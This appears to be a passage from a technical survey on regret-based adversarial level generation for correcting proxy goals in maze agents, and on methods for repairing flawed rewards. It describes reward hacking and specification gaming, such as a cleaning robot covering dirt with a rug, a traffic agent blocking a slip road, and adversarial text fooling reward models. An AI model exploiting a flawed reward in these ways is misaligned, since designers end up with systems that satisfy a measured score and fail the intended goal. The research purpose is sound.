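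Designers can check an estimator on a version of the task small enough for a solver to compute the true regret. They should use an agent known to follow a proxy, such as a mouse trained only on corner mazes, because a merely incompetent agent won't show whether the estimator can detect a wrong goal. The test levels should include corner, moved-cheese and sealed mazes, and the designers should repeat the comparison as the mouse goes to the corner more consistently. The share of high-regret levels that score high enough to enter the buffer is more informative than the overall correlation between estimated and true regret, because an estimator may rank thousands of ordinary mazes well and still give zero to the few that expose the proxy.

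## Running the method and judging the result: the grid-world experiments

Most of the experiments described so far measured how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether an adversary can also correct a wrong goal. They built three maze tasks, each with a known proxy, and made the levels that expose the proxy as rare as one in 100,000. They compared training on random levels with two adversarial methods, level replay and ACCEL. The adversarial methods usually corrected the wrong goal even when the exposing levels were too rare for random training to do so, but their success depended on how they estimated regret and produced new levels.

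### Three tasks with a known proxy

All three tasks use a 13-by-13 grid in which each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse has at most 128 steps.

| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| True goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests |
| Proxy goal | Reach the top-left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys as well as chests |
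| Ordinary level | Cheese in the corner | Cheese and dish on the same square | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing level | Cheese anywhere | Cheese and dish placed separately | 10 keys, 3 chests |
| Training steps | 200 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| Runs per setting | 8 | 3 | 5 |

In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to the dish first never gets the cheese. An agent trained only on levels where the two are in the same place could learn to seek either one just as easily, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues biased the task towards the dish, which is the proxy. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. The researchers gave the cheese one grid and the dish six identical ones.

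In Keys and Chests, opening a chest earns a reward of 1 and uses up a key. With 3 keys and 10 chests, picking up every key is sensible. With 10 keys and 3 chests, seven of the keys are useless, and a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them. The distinction between ordinary and distinguishing levels is less sharp here than in the cheese tasks. For example, if all ten keys lie on the way to the chests, collecting them takes no extra time.

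### The training runs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew a share $\alpha$ of the training levels from a generator that makes mostly distinguishing levels, and the rest from one that makes ordinary levels. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. They trained agents on each mixture with domain randomization and with two versions each of robust level replay and ACCEL, one using the max-latest estimate of regret and the other using the exact best return from a solver.

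For the cheese tasks, the solver finds the shortest path. For Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 plans. There are 6 orders in which to take the three scarce objects, 720 ways to pick three of the ten plentiful ones in order, and 5 ways to interleave the two lists so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could change the walls and the starting square but not the position of the cheese. In Keys and Chests, they could move individual objects but not change how many there were. ACCEL could therefore make variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

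All the methods used the same network, learning algorithm and number of training steps. Scoring levels required extra play, which raised the time for a run on one GPU from about 40 to 80 minutes in the cheese tasks and from about 60 to 110 minutes in Keys and Chests.

### How few useful levels random training sees

Training alternates between gathering experience and updating the network. In each cycle, 256 copies of the environment run in parallel for 128 steps each, which makes 32,768 steps. If each copy gets one new level per cycle, a run of 200 million steps uses

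$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000}{32{,}768}\times256\approx1.56\text{ million levels}$$

Multiplying by $\alpha$ gives the expected number of distinguishing levels:

| Share of distinguishing levels, $\alpha$ | How often they appear in batches of 256 | Total in 200 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | One every 391 batches | 16 |
| 0.0001 | One every 39 batches | 156 |
| 0.001 | One every 4 batches | 1,560 |
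| 0.01 | 2.6 per batch | 15,600 |
| 0.1 | 26 per batch | 156,000 |

These totals assume that a mouse replays the same level until the cycle ends if it finishes early. This fits the method as described, in which domain randomization draws a new batch of levels for each cycle and gathers experience in that batch. If every new episode used a new level, a mouse that took ten steps per maze would see about 13 times as many levels. The total at the lowest share would then be about 200 distinguishing levels instead of 16, which is still only one in 100,000.

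The adversarial methods draw levels from the same mixture, but some draw more often. Level replay scored about two new batches for every batch it trained on, so at the lowest share of distinguishing levels it would have drawn about 31 of them in a run. Even if it had kept them all, they would have filled less than 1% of its 4,096-level buffer. Level replay therefore depends on choosing those few levels repeatedly.

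ACCEL drew only one new batch per training batch, but it can also copy the distinguishing levels in its buffer. If each of these levels produced one successful copy per round, a single level would become 4,096 after 12 rounds.

### Where each method failed

After training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured each agent's average return on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

| Task | Domain randomization | Adversarial methods |
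|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Failed until $\alpha$ was about 0.1 | All succeeded at 0.01, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Succeeded from about 0.01 | Succeeded at some lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Failed until $\alpha$ was about 0.1 | Results depended on the regret estimate |

ACCEL with exact regret did best, resisting the proxy in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with max-latest was the least robust adversarial method overall. When $\alpha$ was zero, neither adversary could reach the distinguishing levels.

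The adversaries worked by making distinguishing levels more common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that these levels made up a larger share of the adversary's selections than of the underlying mixture in every case except Keys and Chests with max-latest. They plot the increases on a logarithmic scale without giving figures. The share fell as $\alpha$ fell, which explains why most of the methods eventually failed.

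With random training in Cheese in the Corner, the mouse learned to seek the cheese when about a tenth of its levels were distinguishing. If an adversary has to reach a similar share, it must make these levels roughly ten times as common when $\alpha$ is 0.01, but 10,000 times as common when $\alpha$ is 0.00001. Copying levels makes the larger increase much more feasible.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization, probably because the mouse rarely gets a high return by chance when chests are scarce. Level replay with the same estimate also suffered, but less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage, which is plausible because it fills its buffer with copies of whatever levels score well, even if the score is wrong. The problem was the estimate, since ACCEL succeeded in the same task with exact regret.

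The best results come from a solver written for each task, which is the main obstacle to using the method elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the solver to simulate a better estimator than is currently available.

### Which levels the edits could reach

ACCEL's edits in the main experiments never moved the cheese, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried three other kinds of edit. Each variant makes 12 small changes to a level. In the restricted variants, some of these changes can reset the cheese, which puts it on a random square with probability $\alpha$ and in the corner otherwise. The last column of the table follows from these rules.

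| Variant | Changes made to each copy | Chance that a copy of a moved-cheese maze still has its cheese out of the corner, at $\alpha=0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (main experiments) | 12 that leave the cheese alone | 100% |
| Binomial | 12, each with a 1 in 12 chance of resetting the cheese | 35% |
| Constant | 11 that leave the cheese alone, then 1 reset | 0.001% |
| Unrestricted | 11 that leave the cheese alone, then 1 that puts it on a random square | About 99% |

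Among the restricted variants, identity performed best, binomial second and constant worst, as expected from the last column. Unlike the identity variant, the constant variant can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. But when distinguishing levels are rare, it almost never does, and it destroys nearly every one it copies. Keeping the rare levels already found therefore mattered more than having a tiny chance of creating new ones.

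The unrestricted variant filled its buffer with distinguishing levels under either regret estimate, even when $\alpha$ was zero. So an adversary can correct a proxy that the original training distribution never exposes, if its edits can reach distinguishing levels.

However, this search was easy. About 99% of the unrestricted edits put the cheese somewhere other than the corner, and a designer who knew to write such an edit could have placed the cheese at random from the start. None of the four variants tries the harder test of searching a large set of edits that were written without the proxy in mind and only rarely expose it.

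Like the identity variant, the binomial variant failed in Keys and Chests with max-latest. The unrestricted variant chose between many keys and many chests by coin flip, so about half of its copies were distinguishing, regardless of which the estimate favoured.

### Longer training and other variations

Random training might eventually catch up, since more steps bring more distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, where random training had done best. They extended random training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, and the adversarial methods to 500 million.

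At $\alpha=0.001$, random training gradually stopped the agent from pursuing the proxy. At lower values of $\alpha$, the extra steps had diminishing returns, and 1.5 billion steps of random training still did worse than most adversarial methods did in 200 million. The adversarial methods' extra scoring time doesn't explain the gap, because 1.5 billion steps of random training take about five hours at the reported speed, compared with 80 minutes for an adversarial run.

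Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is qualitatively more effective as well as more efficient. A simpler explanation is that the agents may have needed about ten thousand distinguishing levels, however many other levels were mixed in. By the earlier calculation, random training succeeded after about 15,600 distinguishing levels at $\alpha=0.01$, and the long training run at $\alpha=0.001$ included about 11,700. But 1.5 billion steps at $\alpha=0.0001$ include only about 1,170, fewer than the 1,560 that hadn't been enough at $\alpha=0.001$.

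The experiment can't rule this out, though it would make little practical difference. At $\alpha=0.00001$, seeing 11,700 distinguishing levels would take about 150 billion steps, or roughly 500 hours for a single run.

Another experiment varied how strongly the observations favoured the dish by changing how many grids it had. When the dish had one grid, like the cheese, all the methods, including domain randomization, were somewhat robust even with a small share of distinguishing levels. Extra grids made mice trained with domain randomization much more likely to seek the dish, but had little effect on those trained with the adversarial methods. The deliberate bias therefore contributed a lot to domain randomization's failures in this task. The adversaries increased the share of distinguishing levels by about the same factor however many grids the dish had, presumably because a mouse that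 misses the cheese has high regret whatever led it to the dish.

In the main experiments, the same generator produced the distinguishing levels for training and testing. A variation on Cheese in the Corner instead kept the cheese within a small region around the corner during training, then placed it anywhere during testing. Random training scored poorly for every region size. The adversaries still made distinguishing levels more common, and in some cases the mouse learned to find cheese well outside the region. This is stronger evidence than the main experiments gave that the mouse had learned the intended goal. But the mouse didn't manage this in every case, so replaying the available distinguishing levels doesn't always teach that goal in full.

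### Blind spots

An average over many random mazes can hide places where the mouse reliably fails. To look for them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fixed the walls and starting square of one maze and made 122 levels, one for each square where the cheese could go. They ran one trained agent from each setting on every level and coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

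Better adversaries and higher values of $\alpha$ generally produced agents that could find the cheese in more places. However, some agents had blind spots, meaning they did badly only when the cheese was in certain squares. These agents had learned something between "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese".

The maps cover one wall layout and the first of eight training runs, so they don't show how common blind spots are. But even a high average success rate doesn't rule them out. A mouse that fails for only one of 122 equally likely cheese positions still succeeds more than 99% of the time. If the failure depended only on the cheese's position, a test of 256 random levels would miss it about 12% of the time.

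### Follow-up work since 2025

These experiments seem to have no published replication or direct extension as of December 2026. Newer work on adversarial training, such as *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, has tested agents' capability, not which goal they learn. The finding that adversaries can correct a proxy in trained agents therefore rests on one study of three small mazes.

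Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) ran the closest follow-up, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, without an adversary. They trained agents on a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls, placing the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of levels and in the corner in the rest. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese only if it was on the way, and later went straight to the cheese. Its behaviour barely changed for long periods between these stages. The two studies share an author, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, so the follow-up isn't fully independent either.

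Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They prove that an idealised Bayesian learner can prefer a simple policy with higher regret until it has seen about $n^*$ episodes, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

Here $\delta\lambda$ is how much more complex the better policy is, and $\delta G$ is how much less regret it has. The estimated complexity averaged about 126 in the corner-seeking stage and 329 in the cheese-seeking stage.

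The formula may explain why rare distinguishing levels are a problem. A corner-seeker has regret only when the cheese has moved, so making these levels 100 times rarer divides $\delta G$ by about 100 and multiplies $n^*/\log n^*$ by 100. An adversary that makes them more common would have the opposite effect. This is an extrapolation, because Elliott and colleagues didn't test rare levels and haven't shown that ordinary training follows the formula exactly.

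A replication wouldn't need much computing power. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments reportedly took about 3,900 GPU-hours in total, with a single run taking less than two. The open-source library *jaxgmg* includes all three tasks and three others. On a laptop, it runs about 3.2 million steps of Cheese in the Corner per second with a mouse that moves at random.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

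A low return in distinguishing levels doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong goal, because it may simply be lost. A test therefore has to check both the agent's goal and its skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with two further measurements, and their checks can be turned into a general procedure:

1. Build separate sets of ordinary and distinguishing levels that the agent hasn't trained on. Use a solver, if there is one, to remove levels where success is impossible.
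2. Stop training and measure the agent's true return on the distinguishing levels.
3. Score the same episodes by the proxy goal.
4. Measure the agent's true return on the ordinary levels.
5. Repeat the second step with an agent trained only on distinguishing levels, to find out what return is realistic.

The three returns together suggest an explanation:

| True return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, distinguishing levels | True return, ordinary levels | Likely explanation |
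|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| Low | High | High | The agent pursues the proxy |
| Low | Low | High | The agent can't cope with the new levels, or pursues some other goal |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent hasn't learned the task |
| High | High | High | The agent achieves both, by chance or on purpose |

The failures in the cheese tasks fit the second row. Every method did well on ordinary levels at every value of $\alpha$, and proxy return was high where true return was low. In Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it difficult to define a proxy reward, so they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. There are at most three chests to open, so a mouse carrying more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake.

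The last row needs a closer look because detours barely reduce true return in these tasks. In the earlier five-by-five room, visiting the wrong corner before fetching the cheese reduced true return by 0.415 with a discount factor of 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 0.999, which makes the reduction about 0.008. A mouse that prefers the corner could therefore still score almost perfectly if it fetched the cheese afterwards. Comparing the mouse's proxy return with that of an agent trained only on distinguishing levels would show whether it visits the corner unusually often.

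This procedure requires the designer to name the proxy, but Brown and Young used a test that assumes less. They put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. An agent that often reaches neither may be unable to navigate the maze or may have learned a different goal, but one that reliably goes to the wrong object can clearly navigate.

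The researchers ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, then gave each object a score for how strongly the agent preferred it. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the other pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence that the agents had stable preferences. But the objects differed only in colour and shape, so the test couldn't reveal a preference for a location such as the corner.

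Testing saved copies of the agent from several points in training is also worthwhile, because in Elliott and colleagues' experiments the same run could produce an agent that sought the corner or one that sought the cheese, depending on when training stopped.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose an agent passes every test level. If it fails on a fraction $p$ of the levels in some distribution, the chance that $n$ independent draws contain no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

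$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Passing all 256 test levels therefore shows that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. As in the earlier search for rare levels, ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 draws.

The levels must be independent draws, and the designer must decide in advance what counts as a failure. The 122 levels of the cheese-position map aren't independent, because they all have the same walls. Levels from the adversary's buffer aren't either, because the adversary selected them for high regret. If a designer uses a set of levels to choose the best of several agents, the designer must test the chosen agent on a fresh set.

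Testing on more levels gives a more precise result for one trained agent, but judging the training method, which might produce a different agent next time, depends on the number of training runs. The approximation $3/n$ is too rough for so few runs. By the exact formula, a method that succeeds in all of 8 runs could still fail up to 31% of the time, and the limit rises to 45% for 5 runs and 63% for 3. The three tasks used these numbers of runs per setting, so even a perfect record in one setting would leave considerable doubt about the method.

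The result also applies only to the distribution that supplied the test levels. Suppose a mouse goes to the corner only when the maze has a wall arrangement found in one test level in 100,000. The mouse would have a 99.7% chance of passing 256 random tests, but it would fail every time in deployment if every maze there had that arrangement. Testing more levels from the original distribution would lower the estimated failure rate on that distribution, but it wouldn't set any limit on the failure rate in deployment.

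A guarantee for every distribution requires a limit on the largest regret in any level. Random sampling can't provide that limit, because a single level outside the sample could have a regret of 1. Testing every value works for one feature at a time, as in the map of 122 cheese positions, but there are far too many levels to test them all.

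## When the reward itself is the flawed proxy

In the maze experiments, the mouse learned from a correct reward. Theorem 2 concerns only return under the training reward, so it protects the intended outcome only if that reward favours the outcome in the levels the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that research on spurious correlations in supervised learning makes a similar assumption. They suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and seek ways to encourage safe behaviour there despite the uncertainty.

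The reward doesn't have to be exact. If the reward for reaching the moved cheese were 0.6 instead of 1, the best routes would be the same. The reward causes problems when another behaviour in the level earns more of it than the intended one.

### Why rewards are least reliable in rare levels

Designers check a reward against the situations they expect. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a designer whose robot has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She rewards it for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass, but doesn't think of lava. A reward that ignores lava and one that penalises it produce the same behaviour on every map without lava, so tests on those maps can't reveal the omission.

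Levels that rarely appear in training also rarely appear in the designer's tests. If one level in 100,000 exposes a mistake in the reward, a designer who checks 1,000 random levels has about a 1% chance of seeing such a level. By the earlier estimate, level replay would draw about 31 of them in one run of the maze experiments. An adversary can therefore easily train the agent in levels where nobody has checked the reward.

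Learned rewards have a similar weakness. A reward model is a network that learns to predict human judgements, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses its predictions as the reward. The human-labelled examples it learns from cover only a small part of what a language model might write. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that leading reward models for text gave high scores to some answers with no punctuation, or with random text in the middle.

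*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses the more specific mistake of rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. In its example, an agent waits in a common state, takes a penalty of 1 to pass through an intermediate state, collects a large reward at the goal and then returns to the common state. If the reward at the goal is 100 and each wait lasts about 100 steps, an agent that keeps making the trip averages a reward of about 0.97 per step.

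Now suppose the written reward is 5 in the intermediate state instead of −1. Making the trip then averages about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state gives 5 per step, even though an agent that stays there gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. The mistake is harmless wherever the agent has to move on, so it could go unnoticed until a level lets the agent stay. Designers can make this mistake when they add rewards for intermediate steps, as they often do to speed up learning. Human feedback can introduce it too, because people often prefer a situation for what they expect to follow from it.

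### The cleaning grid world

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* gives an example small enough that we can calculate the regret by hand. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can vacuum up dirt one load at a time and empty it into the bin, or throw a rug over the dirt. The proxy reward is the number of squares that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor, up to 24 because the bin's square never counts. The true reward is the number of loads that reach the bin, up to four.

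The table compares two hand-coded policies, with results averaged over 20 random layouts at 40 steps per layout. The regrets follow from the two maximums if four deliveries are possible in every layout.

| | Policy that hides dirt | Honest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy reward | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Final true reward | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Regret computed from the proxy reward | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Regret computed from the true reward | 4.0 | 0.4 |

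The policy that hides dirt scored 24 in all 20 layouts. An adversary that computed regret from the sensor would measure zero regret for it in every layout and slightly positive regret for the honest policy.

A learning agent also found this exploit without an adversary. After training on the sensor's score in one fixed layout, it reached a proxy reward of 23, covered two dirty squares and delivered nothing.

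The proposed fix charges a penalty each time the robot covers dirt, and another if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each dirty square that disappears from the sensor's view ends up as a delivery or as one of these two penalised events, so

$$\text{gain in proxy reward}=\text{deliveries}+\text{penalised events}$$

Subtracting one point per penalised event makes the proxy reward equal to the true reward. An agent trained with a penalty of two points per event stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four loads. Demonstrations of cleaning without cheating, which made up half of each training batch, also helped. The penalty works because the designer already knew both ways to cheat, so this method can correct a known flaw in a reward but not find an unknown one.

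### How an adversary could train an exploit in

An adversary that uses a flawed reward to compute regret could also make a well-behaved agent worse. Suppose the cleaning robot never hides dirt, but in some layouts it runs out of time with one dirty square left. Its proxy reward there is 23, and throwing a rug over the last square would raise the reward to 24, so its proxy regret is 1. In layouts where it finishes the job, its proxy regret is 0. The adversary will choose the layouts where the robot runs out of time, and training there rewards the robot for using the rug.

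When the learner does exactly what the designer intends, its regret under the flawed reward is, by definition, the extra return that the best exploit would earn. The adversary therefore ranks levels by how much the learner could gain by exploiting the reward.

Suppose a bug in one maze in 100,000 lets the mouse collect the same cheese three times. A mouse that takes the cheese once and stops has a regret of 2 in that maze and 0 in all the others. Training on random mazes would include about 16 such mazes in 200 million steps, probably too few for the mouse to learn to exploit the bug. A regret adversary could replay them until the mouse did learn, just as the adversary replays moved-cheese mazes when the reward is correct.

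Theorem 2 also applies to the flawed reward, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret can't behave as intended in a level where an exploit earns more than $\varepsilon$ extra reward. Better estimates of regret can also make this problem worse. A solver that works from the reward code would find the triple cheese immediately, while the max-latest estimator would miss it until the mouse happened to collect the cheese a second time.

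These conclusions follow from the definitions. The cleaning experiments didn't include an adversary, and documented cases of a regret adversary training an exploit into an agent are hard to find.

The risk seems greater when the adversary writes the reward as well as the level. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single language model both to write environments as code, including their rewards, and to solve them. As a designer, the model is rewarded for how much a hint raises its return as a solver. That increase could be large if the code contained a loophole and the hint revealed it. The training recipe includes measures against reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward).

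### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed correcting a flawed reward with information about the circumstances in which the designer wrote it. Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

$$P(\hat R\mid R,\theta_{\text{train}})\propto\exp\left(\beta\,V^{R}(\pi_{\hat R};\theta_{\text{train}})\right)$$

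Here $\hat R$ is the written reward, $R$ is a candidate for the true reward, $\pi_{\hat R}$ is the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate.

If the training map has no lava, candidates that value a square of lava at −10, 0 and +10 all explain the written reward equally well. The robot then plans for the worst case, choosing the route $\xi$ that maximises

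$$\min_{R\in\mathcal{S}}R(\xi)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is a sample of plausible rewards and $R(\xi)$ is the total reward along the route. A short cut through one square of lava could cost 10, so the robot goes around it if the detour costs less. The designer answers no further questions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid-world where the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even with only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a familiar terrain type, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

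The drawback of planning for the worst case is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving the problem.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this into a search for the most useful questions. Their method, ReQueST, first learns from recorded experience how the environment works. It then invents a sequence of states and actions, $\tau$, that maximises

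$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful the sequence would be as a question, $p(\tau)$ is how likely it is under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it must be. In each round, ReQueST produces one sequence for each of four versions of $J$:

- disagreement among several reward models, to find cases where they are uncertain;
- high predicted reward, to find behaviour that the models wrongly approve of;
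- low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- distance from earlier questions, to add variety.

In ReQueST, a person labels each step of the sequence as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward models train on those labels. Of its searches, the one for high predicted reward is the closest to looking for an exploit. Unlike the regret adversary, ReQueST collects labels on the behaviour before any agent trains on the learned reward.

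Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users who answered according to a known true reward. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started beside the goal in training but near the trap in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. Methods that queried users only about behaviour in the real training environment learned of no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

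That comparison tested ReQueST under favourable conditions, because Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that ordinary training would rarely reach the trap. ReQueST's queries could cover any position on the map, including ones the agent couldn't reach from its starting point. In a car-racing task, by contrast, it did best when the generated sequences had to be physically possible. Like a level generator, ReQueST is limited to situations that its model can produce.

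### Choosing the next environment for the designer

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, combined the probabilities from inverse reward design with a search over environments. Their method keeps a set of plausible true rewards and picks the environment where the designer's next answer should reduce the uncertainty most:

$$f(\theta)=H(R)-\mathbb{E}\left[H(R\mid\text{answer in }\theta)\right]$$

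$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" are equally likely to be the true goal, so the uncertainty is one bit. In a corner maze, both goals lead to the same route, so a reward that works there doesn't show which one the designer meant, and $f$ is 0. In a moved-cheese maze, a reliable answer identifies the true goal, and $f$ is 1.

The designer must write a reward that works in the new environment, or in all the environments so far. Researchers He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other vehicles. They compared the environments they chose with random ones and with the most crowded ones.

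Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's own institution designed rewards over four rounds with each method. He and Dragan then counted violations of seven rules, including collisions and leaving the road. The rewards designed with their method led to the fewest violations in new environments. The environments their method proposed often looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. Others exposed bad driving that broke none of the seven rules, such as narrowly missing another car.

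The method must plan the car's route for every plausible reward in every candidate environment. This is fast for a simple driving model but impractical if each plan requires training a new agent. He and Dragan say that combining the method efficiently with reinforcement learning is an open problem.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to add to it. Each round of their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, has four steps:

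1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Pair its runs with runs from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far and add it to the original reward.

The method is designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair of runs correctly. It corrects wrong rankings, preferably by lowering the worse run's reward rather than raising the better run's. This suits reward functions that give too much reward to some unforeseen behaviour.

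The reference policy makes the mistake visible. In one test, a robot has to water tomatoes but can also step on a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. If the robot heads for the sprinkler in every run, comparing those runs shows only that passing a few tomatoes on the way is better than passing none. Comparing them with a reference policy that ignores the sprinkler and waters even three tomatoes shows that staying on the sprinkler is a mistake.

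The other tests covered traffic control, insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions. In the traffic task, the original reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the agent maximised it by blocking a slip road so that nobody could join the motorway. After two rounds of repair, the method did substantially better than every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in three of the four tasks. In traffic control, it matched the best alternative. In the insulin task, however, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse.

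Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated all the judgements from the true reward, with some random error. They used 361 per round in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. These counts are large partly because the method compares every run of one policy with every run of the other. The 6,241 pandemic comparisons come from 158 runs, so a person who could rank or score whole runs might need to make far fewer judgements.

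They also prove that, with error-free judgements and some other idealised conditions, the agent is at least as good as the reference policy once its behaviour stops changing between rounds. It may still be far from the best, because the comparisons provide no reason to change anything if the agent already beats the reference policy and the reward ranks the two correctly.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

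Liu and colleagues, whose work on correlated proxies came up earlier, ask for no new judgements. They assume a correlation of $r$ in the situations that a reference policy visits, and show that preparing for the worst reward that fits is equivalent to maximising

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]^2}$$

Here $\hat R$ is the proxy reward, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]$ is the agent's average $\hat R$. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions departs from the reference policy's. The expression gives, in standard deviations, the smallest improvement in true reward over the reference policy that the assumption allows.

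Suppose $r$ is 0.9. An agent that exploits the proxy averages 2, but behaves very differently from the reference policy, with $\chi^2=29$. Its guaranteed improvement is $1.8-0.436\times5$, or about −0.38, so it might be worse than the reference policy. A more cautious agent averages only 1.5, with $\chi^2=5$. Its guaranteed improvement is about 0.63, so the method ranks it higher.

In five test environments, this method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that also penalised departures from the reference policy but treated the proxy as fixed. But it offers little help in the levels an adversary finds. If the reference policy never visits a situation, the assumed correlation doesn't constrain the true reward there, and the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. The guarantee therefore covers only agents that stay within situations the reference policy visits. Even an agent that avoids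 exploits can't meet this condition if the adversary's level starts it outside those situations.

### Training the reward model against an adversary

Bukharin and colleagues aim the adversary at the reward model instead of the agent. They train a language model to write answers that one reward model, $R_1$, scores highly and another, $R_2$, scores badly. The adversary maximises

$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)$$

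for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, with $\lambda$ usually above 1, provided that $R_1$ scores the answer above a typical one. The method then adds about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one, and trains a new reward model from scratch.

This needs no extra human labels because the method assumes that an answer with large enough disagreement is bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested that assumption in a simulation where the true score was known. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the adversary's answers. Their attacks succeeded over 80% of the time against three leading reward models.

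After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked, and RLHF could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. A different attack might still succeed. The method also has a blind spot like PAIRED's. If both reward models overrate the same bad answer, they disagree only slightly, so the adversary gets little reward for writing it.

### How many human judgements each method needs

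| Method | What people provide | Judgements in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The original reward | None beyond that |
| ReQueST | A label for each step of an imagined sequence | Four sequences per round, with simulated users |
| Assisted reward design | A reward for each new environment | Four rounds per method, with 14 experts |
| Reward repair | A choice between two runs | 361 to 6,241 per round, all simulated |
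| Worst correlated reward | A reference policy and an assumed correlation | None |
| Adversarial reward-model training | The original preference data | None beyond that |

The methods can't be ranked directly because they use different units of human input. An expert needs some time to write a reward for a driving task, while choosing the better of two runs may take a few seconds. The methods that need no new judgements depend on an assumption about where the reward is likely to be wrong, and a regret adversary is good at finding levels where such assumptions fail.

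A designer could combine the two approaches by having a person check each level in the buffer before the learner trains on it. The person would watch the behaviour that earns the most reward and say whether the designer intended it. Checking a full buffer of 4,096 levels would take fewer judgements than one round of reward repair in the pandemic task, though new levels would also need checking as they entered the buffer.

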